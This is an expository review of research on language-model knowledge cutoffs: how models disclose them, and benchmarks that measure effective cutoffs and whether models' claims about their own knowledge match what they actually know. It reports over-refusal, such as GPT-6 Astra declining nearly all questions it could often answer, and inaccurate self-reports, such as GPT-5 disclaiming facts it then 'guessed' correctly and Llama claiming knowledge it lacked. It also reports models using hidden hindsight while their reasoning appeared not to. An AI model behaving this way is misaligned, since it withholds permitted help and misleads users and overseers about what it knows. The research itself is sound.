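The same page has a template for programs that should answer only from documents the developer supplies. It instructs the model to treat anything the documents don't mention as "completely untruthful", and then to reply that the information is not available. The reply is right, but the reasoning treats missing information as false, which is the same mistake a model makes when it says "That didn't happen" about an event missing from its training data.

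Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* is more careful. It warns that a broad instruction such as "do not guess" can make the model fail at basic arithmetic or at combining information from different parts of a document. It also says the model may invent something plausible about an obscure place, and advises splitting such tasks into two steps. The model first checks that it has the information. If it can't verify this, it answers "No Info" and stops; otherwise it replies. This method is aimed at coverage gaps, but without a search tool, the model has to judge its memory using the same memory that would have produced the invention.

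### Blanket and targeted disclosure

Chatbots used to disclose their cutoffs far more freely. In 2023, ChatGPT often began replies with "As an AI language model" and a reminder that its knowledge ended in September 2021. Users complained that this disclaimer appeared on questions that later events couldn't have affected, and that it sometimes replaced an answer the model could have given.

This style of answer lasted for years. *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling*, by the developer tanaikech (2025), reproduces Gemini's reply that it had no clock or live internet access and that its training data had "a specific cutoff date", which it didn't give. The reply was accurate, but a user couldn't act on it. Putting the current time in the system prompt was the more useful fix.

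There is still a reasonable case for a blanket disclaimer. It is true, it takes no judgement, and it covers the answers that are wrong without any sign of trouble. The objection that it gives no reason to doubt one answer more than another can be put in numbers. Let s be the share of answers that are out of date, h the share of those that get a caveat, and f the share of sound answers that get one anyway. Then:

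P(out of date | caveat) = sh / [sh + (1 − s)f]

When h and f are equal, the right-hand side reduces to s, so the caveat leaves the reader as doubtful as before. This happens with a blanket disclaimer, where h and f both equal 1.

The table applies this to 1,000 answers, of which 100 are out of date. The detection rates are made up.

| Policy | Answers with a caveat | Share of those out of date | Outdated answers without a caveat |
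| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No caveats | 0 | – | 100 of 1,000 |
| Caveat on every answer | 1,000 | 10% | 0 |
| Catches 80% of outdated answers, flags 5% of sound ones | 125 | 64% | 20 of 875 |
| Catches 30% of outdated answers, flags 5% of sound ones | 75 | 40% | 70 of 925 |

Targeted disclosure clearly works best in the third row. In the fourth, 7.6% of answers without a caveat are out of date, hardly better than the 10% under a policy of silence, so the absence of a caveat gives users false reassurance. A blanket disclaimer is defensible for a model like that. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how well the model can spot its own outdated answers, which researchers can measure.

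A company can also do both by printing a general notice beside the chat box, as several chat apps do, so that the answers need only the specific caveats. People may not read the notice, however.

### Whether the model can tell what is relevant

To follow the instruction "only when relevant", the model must be able to recognise a relevant case. Sometimes it can do this without knowing whether its own answer is out of date. For example, Claude can see that a question concerns an officeholder and that several months have passed since May.

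Anthropic has written other rules that don't rely on the model's sense of what it knows. Between July and 30 October, it added a section on over-the-counter medicines for children to the Opus 5 prompt. When a parent asks about a dose, Claude should look up the product's label. If it can't search or can't find the label, it must not give a number from memory, and should send the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. The rule applies even though Claude may well remember the right dose, because a small error could hurt an infant.

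A rule in the Opus 4.7 prompt, quoted by Willison, covers the opposite mistake of disclaiming too much. Claude may say it lacks access to something, such as a user's calendar, only after searching its available tools and finding nothing suitable. The same approach would suit knowledge gaps when Claude can search the web, since a failed search is better grounds for "I don't know" than an impression.

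If the question gives no cue and the model has no tool to check with, disclosure depends on the model noticing its own doubt and voicing it. Anthropic's evaluation of Opus 5 found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Opus 5 also made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. These results bear on the rule that Claude should say when it isn't certain, though they aren't specific to outdated facts. If the model was unsure in those cases, better instructions or training might get it to say so.

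That would not be enough for a fact that changed after the cutoff. The model may have learned the old fact from thousands of pages, and nothing it learned would mark that fact as doubtful. Opus 5 could be perfectly calibrated about who held an office in May 2026 and still be wrong about who held it in November. Any doubt has to come from comparing the cutoff with the current date, and a model that skips that comparison has no reason to mention its cutoff.

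## Dated Data and LLMLagBench: measuring where a model's knowledge ends

Comparing the cutoff with today's date only helps if the cutoff is right for the subject in question. One date can't be right for every subject, because training text comes from many sources, which end at different times and often include several versions of the same page. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone using a model for tax advice. The developer reports a 2023 cutoff, but the model has learned the 2022 tax code.

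"Dated Data", a paper from Johns Hopkins University, introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to estimate one from a model's predictions. In November 2025, researchers at the University of Lodz in Poland published LLMLagBench, which uses a model's answers to questions about the news. For one of Meta's Llama models, the two methods give dates almost four years apart.

### Estimating a cutoff from a model's predictions

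Dated Data relies on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. A model that assigns every token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2.

Suppose the web page for Port Ellery has a ten-token sentence naming Ruiz as mayor, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.5. A newer version changes only the name, to "Adeyemi", which the model gives a probability of 0.01. Perplexity is 2 on the old version and about 3 on the new one, so the model has evidently learned the old one. In a 512-token passage, the same change would raise perplexity only from 2 to about 2.015, which is why the method needs many pages.

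Cheng and colleagues took Wikipedia's 5,000 most edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest. This removes oddities, such as an article that somebody replaced with a redirect for a month. Perplexities from unrelated models aren't comparable, so they rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1:

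relative perplexity in month m = (Pₘ − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Pₘ is the average for month m, and P_min and P_max are the model's lowest and highest monthly averages. The month that scores 0 is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Some curves are nearly flat around their lowest point, so the result is better read as a range of dates. The dates remained reliable with only 100 articles but became unreliable with 50.

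The method gives the right answer in a case where the answer is known. The Pile, a public training dataset, includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and three families of models trained on it had their lowest perplexity on versions from around that month. RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's first LLaMA model, was trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019.

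### Why the effective cutoff is earlier

To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of public training data for text resembling the 5,000 articles. They kept a document if changing at most a fifth of it would turn it into a version of one of the articles, and dated it to the month of the closest version. In RedPajama, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found dated from before 2023.

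Most of the old versions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use heavily. Each release has a date, but many of its pages are much older. A release from 2023 contains copies of Wikipedia articles as they stood in 2016. So a developer who adds the newest release also adds more old text.

Developers try to remove repeated text before training, but this step missed many copies. Some differed only in citation numbers or blank spaces, and RedPajama contained exact duplicates. The developers of Falcon-RW, another open model, excluded everything from wikipedia.org, but other websites had copied the articles, and the model ended up with an effective Wikipedia cutoff of about January 2020. The official copy of Wikipedia contains each article once, so if the web text contains four older copies of an article, the current version is only one of five in the training data.

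Removing duplicates can also make a model's knowledge more out of date. The developers of the Pile had deliberately repeated their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When others trained the same model on a version of the Pile without the repeats, the sharp low point in March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. Because the two models differ in little else, this is the best evidence in the paper that the effective cutoff depends on the number of copies. It also suggests that developers could remedy the problem by deliberately repeating the newest version.

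Newspaper articles gave a cleaner result than Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues used 500 New York Times articles per month to test models whose web text ended in 2020, and perplexity began to rise in early 2020, as expected. Articles usually don't change after publication, so the training data doesn't usually contain older versions of them.

The problem has persisted in later models. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test on five models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, all with cutoffs of December 2023, and found lowest points between September 2018 and November 2020. Most commercial assistants are harder to test because the method needs the probability of every token. The Johns Hopkins group tested some models with secret training data, but Marc Marone told Ai2 that they couldn't verify those findings as they could for OLMo, because that requires seeing the data.

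### Estimating a cutoff from answers about the news

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses only a model's answers, so the test also works on commercial models. The researchers collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. People then selected 1,713 questions, about seven a week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke. One question is who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They rejected questions such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

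The prompt tells the model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. A second model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 against the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two people (Cohen's kappa was 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers then put the scores in date order and looked for changepoints, the dates at which the average shifts. Their algorithm, PELT, divides the timeline into segments. In its usual form for shifts in an average, it minimises

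Σ (sᵢ − m)² + β · K

where sᵢ is the score on question i, m is the average score in that question's segment, K is the number of changepoints and β is a penalty for each one. Extra changepoints always improve the fit, so the penalty keeps the algorithm from adding one for every small dip. They also counted refusals separately, since a model may decline to answer a question about something it has in fact learned.

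The table gives the results for three models. Where a model has several figures, they are for successive periods.

| | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported cutoff | November 2024 | January 2025 | July 2024 |
| Self-reported cutoff | late 2023 | April 2024 | September 2021 |
| Changepoints | November 2024, January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | September 2023 |
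| Average score | 1.67 before the first changepoint | 1.25, then 0.93, then 0.05 | 0.72, then 0.19 |
| Refusals | 6.5%, rising to 77.0% | 28.7%, then 46.8%, then 95.1% | 5.9%, then 32.2% |

Grok 4 comes closest to having a clear cutoff. It did well on questions about events up to late 2024, but on later events its scores fell and its refusals rose. xAI reports the same cutoff date, while the model's own answer was about a year too early.

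Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped by a quarter for events from early 2023 and collapsed for those from December 2024, close to Anthropic's reported cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic first trained the model on text up to early 2023 and later added a limited amount of newer material.

GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, has the widest gap between its reported and effective cutoffs, at about ten months. (OpenAI's sample instructions give June 2024, not July, which makes little difference.) It refused only a third of the questions after its changepoint and answered most of the rest wrongly. A user asking about 2024 would therefore often have got an invented answer, even about events before the model's reported cutoff.

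Its self-reported cutoff is almost three years too early. Pęzik and colleagues suspect either cautious training or poor self-assessment. There may be a simpler explanation. September 2021 is the date in ChatGPT's old disclaimer, which people copied all over the web, and GPT-OSS-120B may just be repeating it. Three other models in the study, one of them from another developer, also gave September 2021 as their only answer. (For one of the three, GPT-3.5 Turbo, that matches the reported cutoff.)

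### Current results

Pęzik and colleagues also maintain a public leaderboard, which by August 2026 included several newer models. It gives average scores for each month.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Changepoints | Last month before the final decline | End of the decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | December 2024 | 1.57 in November 2024 | 0 in February 2025 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | June and October 2024 | 1.86 in May 2024 | 0.03 in December 2024 |
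| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | August 2022, January 2025 | 1.50 in December 2024 | 0 in June 2025 |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | none | February 2023, September 2024 | 0.71 in August 2024 | 0.07 in November 2024 |

Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge of the news declines over about three months of events, and GPT-5's over seven. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0 on events from June 2025, two months before its reported cutoff. Each month has only about 30 questions, so small differences between months mean little, but these declines are far too large to be due to chance.

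The leaderboard's questions still end in October 2025, so it can't show where the knowledge of a model with a 2026 cutoff ends. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) cover that period for financial facts in *FinCutBench*. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, half in Chinese and half in English. They then fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts level, slopes down and levels off again. The effective cutoff is the first month of the lower level.

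For Claude Haiku 5.5, that month is June 2026, the same as Anthropic's reported cutoff, but the model's accuracy had been falling since October 2025. For GPT-5.6 Sol it is also June 2026, four months after OpenAI's reported cutoff, so a reported date can be too early as well as too late. Newer material from post-training might explain this, though Li and colleagues didn't test for it.

The effective cutoff also depended on the subject. Haiku 5.5 reached its lower level in March 2026 on market movements, in June on industries and supply chains, and in August on economic data and government policy. Google reports a cutoff of March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but January 2025 for some subjects, which suggests a similar pattern.

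### Why the two methods disagree

Researchers have run both tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Meta reports a cutoff of December 2023, but the Wikipedia test gives May 2019, the news test March 2023, and the verb-tense method April 2023. The news test used the post-trained version, but that alone is unlikely to explain the nearly four-year gap between its result and the Wikipedia test's.

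The main reason is that the tests measure different things. The Wikipedia test finds which version of an article the model predicts best. A model can predict the 2019 wording of an article on a football club and still correctly name the 2022 league winner, because newspapers reported the result. The method wasn't designed to find the end of the training data, but Van Adrichem and colleagues count the gap between the Wikipedia date and the end of the data as its error.

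How much this matters to users is less clear. According to Ai2, a model with an old effective cutoff may often draw on outdated documents when it answers factual questions. That is plausible, but Cheng and colleagues measured how well models predicted text and didn't ask them any questions. They also used Wikipedia's most edited articles. A less edited article, such as one on a small town, may have fewer old versions in the training data, and perhaps no recent one.

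Comparing the models reveals a problem with the news test. Twelve of them, from nine developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon, had their first changepoint between 12 and 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have finished a phase of training in the same fortnight, so Pęzik and colleagues' explanation for Claude Sonnet 4's first drop is doubtful. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the companies may have relied on the same web text, which covered later events less. Gemini 3 Pro shows no drop there, so at least a very capable model could answer the later questions.

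Li and colleagues checked whether the newer models' accuracy fell simply because the questions had become harder to guess, in which case older models should have declined as well. They gave the questions to four older models from the Qwen2.5 family, whose average accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing and declined less than that of the newer models.

### Missing text, weak recall and trained refusal

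A low score for a given month has at least three possible causes. The training data may contain nothing about the events, or too few articles for the model to retain the facts. Or the model may have learned the facts, but post-training has taught it to decline questions about that period. In that last case, it would be false to tell the user that the model has no information.

A refusal count doesn't show whether a model can detect that it lacks an answer or refuses any question with a recent date. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95.1% of the questions about events after December 2024, which fits either explanation. Pęzik and colleagues compared a version of Mistral Small with a model that others had made by training it further. The original attempted only 15 of the questions about 2025 and got them all wrong. The other model attempted far more and got full marks on 20 of 252 questions from after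 its cutoff, which the researchers attribute to guessing and grading errors. So two closely related models can refuse at very different rates even when they have about the same lack of knowledge.

Models can also refuse for reasons unrelated to what they know. Llama's standard prompt has a line giving its cutoff as December 2023, directly above today's date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that changing the second date to certain other dates lowered the accuracy of two small Llama models by at least ten percentage points, on tests where the date is irrelevant. In all of those cases, between 11% and 52% of the answers contained a refusal or an objection to the date. This happened with dates both before and after the cutoff. Four other model families have a similar line in their prompts and didn't lose a significant amount of accuracy, so the problem seems specific to Llama.

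Multiple-choice questions, which FinCutBench uses in its main test, largely remove the problem because the model has to pick an answer. But recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, so a model may choose the right inflation figure from four options and be unable to produce it when a user asks.

A model's answers don't show whether a text was missing from its training data or was included but poorly recalled. Only someone who can search the training data can tell, which is why Cheng and colleagues needed open models. The difference matters when a developer wants to report a cutoff, because a model may make little use of text it was trained on. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests whether models can spot made-up citations, includes a Qwen model with training data up to June 2025 that still did poorly on recent papers.

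### What an accurate disclosure would look like

A single cutoff is easy to state, and for most questions an error of a few months does no harm. The error matters when a user asks about an event from the months in which the model's knowledge is fading. The formula used earlier for Maduro's capture shows why, because it depends on d, the chance that a real event left a trace in what the model learned. Claude Opus 4.5's scores suggest that d falls gradually. The table roughly estimates d as the model's share of full marks, and again assumes that the event had a 50% chance of happening.

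| Date of the event | Score out of 2 | d | Probability that it happened, given no trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 20% |
| January 2025 | 1.09 | 0.55 | 31% |
| February 2025 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 41% |
| March 2025 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 47% |
| June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

If the model goes by its reported cutoff of August 2025, it will treat March 2025 as well covered by its training data. If a user then mentioned an event from that month that was missing from the data, the model would deny that it happened. ChatGPT made the same mistake about Maduro, except that here the event came before the reported cutoff.

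Using the date at which knowledge starts to fade would avoid this, but the model would then disclaim things it does know, as GPT-5.4 did with its wrong date. It seems better to give the model both dates. Anthropic already publishes two dates for some models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, "reliable" knowledge ends in February 2025 and the training data end in July 2025. Li and colleagues estimated an effective cutoff of February 2025, although repeating the analysis on resampled questions gave dates from July 2024 to April 2025. With both dates, a model could answer normally about events before the first date and say that it can't know about events after the second. For events in between, it could say, "I don't have a record of that, but I know little about events after January 2025, so it may well have happened."

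Two dates still don't account for differences between subjects, and no developer could list a date for every subject. The model can often date the fact instead, as in "US inflation was 2.9% in July 2024, which is the latest figure I have." The user can then see how old the information is without any mention of a cutoff. This only works if the model has learned the date along with the fact. That is likely for inflation figures, which almost always appear with a month, but a page naming the mayor of Port Ellery may have no date.

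A cutoff date also doesn't measure how much the model knows about the period before it. Haiku 4.5 got 37.0% of the FinCutBench questions right for January 2025, the month before its effective cutoff. With four options, a model that knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4, so 37.0% corresponds to knowing about 16%. When a user asks how much a particular Chinese stock rose in some month of 2024, the model should say that it doesn't reliably know such figures for any month. Warning only that its information ends in February 2025 would suggest that its earlier figures are reliable.

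Finally, the model has to detect when a question depends on the date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. It based its answer on older, less protective US limits and expressed no doubt. The EU had made that level its legal limit in February 2024, two months after the model's reported cutoff. The cutoff Meta reported was accurate enough to justify a caveat, but the model gave none in response to a question that contained no year or word like "current".

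## FinDendro: comparing what models know with what they say they know

Llama 3.1 70B relied on outdated blood lead limits without expressing any doubt, but that doesn't show whether it could have recognised the problem if asked. Testing this requires checking both whether a model gets a fact right and whether it claims to know that same fact. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did both for 2,226 facts about the US economy. Its benchmark, FinDendro, dates from 30 October 2026 and is the most direct test so far of whether to trust a model's report of its own knowledge. Three of the four large models tested knew more than they claimed to.

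### Why backtests need this test

To test whether a model can forecast share prices, an investor usually runs a backtest, which compares the model's forecasts for a past period with what happened. A long period is better, because a few months of results aren't enough to distinguish skill from luck. But if the period falls before the end of the training data, that data may include the outcomes. The model's forecasts would then rely partly on recall, and it would do worse at forecasting future prices.

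*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that a model often reproduced past economic and financial values almost exactly. Li and colleagues measured how the end of a model's knowledge affects a backtest. They had four models, plus an older one as a control, rank 30 US assets by expected return, and compared the rankings with actual returns. The correlation between rankings and returns fell by 0.33, relative to the control, from the months before the four models' knowledge began to fade to the months after it ended. The drop was not significant for Chinese assets, and the models' errors in forecasting company earnings didn't grow significantly more than the control's. Leaked knowledge therefore doesn't inflate every backtest, though three of the four models had only three months of data after their knowledge ended.

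FinDendro tests three safeguards that backtesters rely on: starting the test after the developer's reported cutoff, asking the model what it knows, and telling it to answer as if it were some earlier date. An assistant that discloses its limits to ordinary users similarly depends on a cutoff date and some sense of which facts it knows.

### One inflation figure, four prompts

The facts run from January 1999 to September 2026. They consist of 1,353 monthly values from twelve economic series, 540 month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Qian and colleagues scored answers against the first published figure, ignoring later revisions.

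One of the facts is that US consumer prices rose by 3.0% in the year to June 2023. Each model gets four separate prompts about this fact and answers each with a single letter.

| Prompt | What the model has to do | Options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | Say what inflation was in June 2023 | 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% or 3.4% |
| Recall | Recall the figure from memory | Each figure twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a guess with "I do not know this value" |
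| Predict | Predict inflation in June 2023 | Each figure twice, once as an outcome the model already knows and once as a prediction |
| Dated prediction | Make the same prediction, assuming that today is 31 May 2023 | The same eight options as for Predict |

The value prompt measures a model's knowledge, and the recall prompt measures its claim about that knowledge. If a model chose 3.0% in the value prompt but picks "I do not know" in the recall prompt, it has disclaimed knowledge of a fact that it got right.

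A model could do well without remembering anything by repeating the previous month's figure. That fails for June 2023, because inflation was 4.0% in May and the nearest option is 3.4%. It works for 47% of the numerical facts, so the researchers left those out of the accuracy score, which reduced the numerical facts to 1,007. For the interest rate, "unchanged" is right in 78% of months. They therefore averaged the accuracy for rises, cuts and unchanged months, so that a model that always answers "unchanged" gets only a third. Chance accuracy on the 1,340 scored facts is then:

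(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

These controls don't stop a model from extrapolating a trend. On facts from after its knowledge ended, GPT-5 still got 33% right.

To find where knowledge ends, Qian and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over two quarters at a time and took the last quarter in which it stayed above this threshold:

T = C + ½(B − C)

C is chance accuracy and B is the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. A model that got 75% of those right would have a threshold of 51%. Similarly, a model's claimed knowledge ends in the last quarter for which it claims to know at least half the share of facts that it claims to know for 2015 to 2020.

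### Under-claiming and over-claiming

The table shows both under-claiming, where a model knows more than it claims to, and over-claiming, where it knows less. The claim rates for all 2,226 facts come directly from the paper, and those for the 1,340 scored facts are calculated from its breakdown by period.

| Model | Right | Claims to know, all facts | Claims to know, scored facts | Right when it claims to know | Right when it disclaims |
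| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 45% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 29% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 52% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37% | 69% | – | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 71% | – | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 got 76% of the scored facts right but claimed to know only 38% of all facts. Counting only the scored facts narrows the gap from 38 points to about 31, which is still a lot of under-claiming. Among the facts it said it didn't know, GPT-5 got 61% right, more than twice the chance level.

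Share prices account for much of this. GPT-5 got 59% of them right but claimed to know only 5%. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then "guessed" $55.51, which was correct. The two small Qwen models instead claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts but scored not far above chance.

Over-claiming is worse for someone who asks an assistant a question, because they get a wrong figure with no warning. With under-claiming, they miss a useful answer or get a correct one with a needless caveat. For a backtester, under-claiming is the dangerous error, because they might keep only the facts GPT-5 says it doesn't know, on the theory that it can't have memorised them. GPT-5 gets 75% of those facts right for the period before its knowledge ends, compared with 33% for later ones. The 61% in the table combines the two periods.

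None of these models is current, but under-claiming persists in at least one recent model. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 1,800 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from January to September 2026. When it had to choose an answer, it got 53.8% right. When it could also answer "IDK", with an instruction to do so only if it lacked the information to choose, it declined 96.4% of the questions and got 98.4% of the rest right. Assuming it would have picked the same options as before, it would have been right on about half of the questions it declined. Declining was sensible for some questions, because they concerned events after its knowledge ended. GPT-5.6 Terra, another recent OpenAI model, was much less cautious, declining 64% of the same questions and getting only 52% of the others right.

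### What "I do not know" can mean

GPT-5 may sometimes have been right to say it didn't know a fact, even when it chose the correct answer. Suppose a model remembers only that US inflation was close to 3% in the summer of 2023. It will pick 3.0% from the four options, but it can't rule out that the real figure was 2.8% or 3.2%. Its correct answer is then a good guess, and "I do not know this value" fairly describes its memory.

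GPT-5 scored 75% on the facts it said it didn't know. A model could get that score by recognising the answer about two-thirds of the time and guessing otherwise, or by vaguely remembering nearly all of the facts. FinDendro can't distinguish between these cases, though asking for the figure without answer options would help.

The prompts also don't specify how sure a model must be to claim it knows something. If GPT-5 claims knowledge only when it is nearly certain, it will say it doesn't know many facts that it is 70% or 80% confident about. Its 95% accuracy on the facts it claims to know is consistent with this. A graded answer such as "probably 3.0%, but I'm not sure of the exact figure" would be more useful to a user than a plain claim to know or not know.

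A backtester has less reason to care whether the disclaimer was honest, because even a vague memory that inflation fell to about 3% is knowledge of the future in a test of forecasts made in May 2023.

A model's claims do help predict which facts it knows. GPT-5 was right 34 percentage points more often on facts it claimed to know than on those it disclaimed. Part of this gap is due to dates, since GPT-5 disclaimed all recent facts and got most of them wrong. When Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period, the gap fell to 18 points. It was 39 points for GPT-4o, the largest of any model, and GPT-4o's accuracy on disclaimed facts was close to chance. For DeepSeek-V3.2 it was only 8 points, so that model's claims are little help in predicting which of two facts from the same year it knows.

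A model's claim about what it knows can be informative without coming from its own memory, since the model might have learned only that some kinds of question are hard. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained models to estimate the probability that they would answer a question correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". After training on trivia, the largest model's estimates were well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other tasks, such as arithmetic and writing code, they were often badly calibrated and mostly too low.

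To separate self-knowledge from question difficulty, they compared two models of the same size, trained on different text, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model gave higher P(IK) estimates to the questions it got right itself. If P(IK) measured only difficulty, both models would have given higher estimates to the same set of questions. The difference was only about six percentage points (for one model, 46% against 41%), so although the estimates contained some self-knowledge, a good deal of what they measured was probably difficulty.

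GPT-5's answers about share prices look similar. Language models often can't recall an exact closing price, and GPT-5 may have learned to say it doesn't know any such price, including the ones it remembers. Kadavath and colleagues' comparison would also work with FinDendro, using facts that only one of two models gets right.

### Llama's claims outlast its knowledge

The next table compares the end of each model's knowledge with the end of its claims and with its self-reported and reported cutoffs.

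| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Self-reported cutoff | Reported cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | July–September 2024 | July–September 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | July–September 2024 | October–December 2024 | July 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | January–March 2023 | April–June 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | April–June 2021 | January–March 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

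GPT-5 did very well here, claiming to know essentially none of the 231 scored facts from after its knowledge ended. ChatGPT did not show this restraint when it denied Maduro's capture. But every FinDendro question names a month, so a model can disclaim a recent fact by comparing that month with its cutoff. It can't do this with a question such as "Who is the mayor of Port Ellery?", which names no date.

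Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to roughly chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed to know facts from the next seven quarters. It claimed to know 22% of the scored facts from after its knowledge ended. Anyone who asked Llama for its cutoff would have got Meta's date, December 2023, which is ten quarters too late for these facts.

The exact quarters are uncertain because each estimate of Llama's accuracy in this period is based on about 60 scored facts, which gives a standard error of roughly six percentage points. When Qian and colleagues repeated the analysis with a lower threshold, Llama's gap stayed at six to seven quarters, while GPT-4o's grew from one to six, so only Llama's gap is well established.

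Pęzik and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on news questions and found drops in its score in February and September 2023. They give October 2023 as its likely cutoff, more than two years later than the FinDendro estimate for the same model. The tests differ in format, but the subject probably matters more. On average, ten news outlets had covered each story that Pęzik and colleagues used. Far fewer pages are likely to give the dollar's average exchange rate for a particular month, and models tend not to retain facts that appear rarely in their training data.

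GPT-5's final drop on the news test comes in October 2024, within weeks of the end of its financial knowledge. GPT-5 is probably much larger than Llama, and larger models recall rare facts better, so the gap between news and finance in one model can't be applied to another. Llama's cutoff of December 2023 is a few months too late for news and two and a half years too late for monthly financial figures, so an assistant built on it would need different caveats for each.

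### Telling a model to answer from the past

The dated prompt tells the model to assume it is the end of the month before the one in question. With this prompt, the share of facts GPT-5 claimed to know already fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero with no loss of accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37% to 46%.

For the period before its knowledge ended, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its dated answers as predictions and got 82% of those right. In a backtest, this would look like forecasting skill. Its accuracy for later months was 39%, so an investor who trusted the labels would have got roughly half the accuracy they expected.

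The drop in claims isn't evidence of dishonesty, because the prompt asked GPT-5 to answer as it would have on that date, and saying it already knew the outcome would have broken that instruction. But the model couldn't answer without its later knowledge. The answer options also revealed some of that knowledge. On 31 May 2023, the latest published inflation figure was 4.9%, for April, so four options between 2.8% and 3.4% showed that inflation was about to fall sharply.

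*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) describes the same problem on general forecasting questions. Models told to ignore knowledge from after a certain date kept an advantage on events that preceded their cutoffs, even when their written reasoning appeared to use only earlier information.

Telling a model the date can even increase its use of hindsight. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of US economic data, some from crises such as the autumn of 2008 and others from calm years, and asked them to predict whether markets would rise or fall. Adding the date to otherwise identical snapshots made Claude Haiku 4.5's predictions more pessimistic for crisis months relative to calm ones, by 38 percentage points.

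Jia then attached false dates 66 months away from the real ones. Most models' predictions tended to follow the false date, so data from a calm month labelled as a crisis month produced gloomier forecasts. The effect of adding a date was clear in all six 2026 models and in four of the five 2025 models, but in none of the three 2024 models where Jia could measure it. Telling a recent model to answer as of September 2008 therefore does little to remove its knowledge of the crash, and may prompt the model to use it.

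Leaving the date out isn't a dependable solution either, because GPT-5.5 identified the right year from the economic data alone for essentially every snapshot up to the end of 2024.

### Ways to verify a self-report

Checking a model's claims about what it knows requires measuring its knowledge independently, which is now fairly cheap. FinDendro needs 8,904 one-letter answers per model. Jia's full test cost $19 to $30 for two mid-priced commercial models and at least $115 for GPT-5.5.

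Measured cutoffs can disagree even within finance. Jia puts the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge in October 2024, four months before Li and colleagues' estimate. Jia's study has both a measured and a reported cutoff for seven models, and for five of them the measured cutoff is three to eight months earlier. Li and colleagues measured cutoffs later than the reported ones for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A backtester should leave a margin after the latest plausible date, while an assistant deciding when to add a caveat should go by the earliest.

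The measurement also has to depend on correct answers, and some tests only partly do. Jia sets a model's cutoff at the last month for which it names a market outcome in more than 10% of repeated attempts. The model's answers must beat chance overall, but the date itself depends on how far forward in time it keeps answering. For Llama 3.1 70B, this gives December 2023, the same date that Meta reports and that appears in Llama's standard prompt. The model may have learned to stop answering there, in which case the date would be closer, in FinDendro's terms, to the end of its claims than to the end of its knowledge.

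Even a good measurement can't show whether a fact was in the model's training data. That requires searching the data. If the search found thousands of reports of June 2023 inflation and the model picked the right figure, a disclaimer would seem to understate what the model knows. If it found none, the correct answer would have to be an inference or a lucky guess. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this search for GPT-5.

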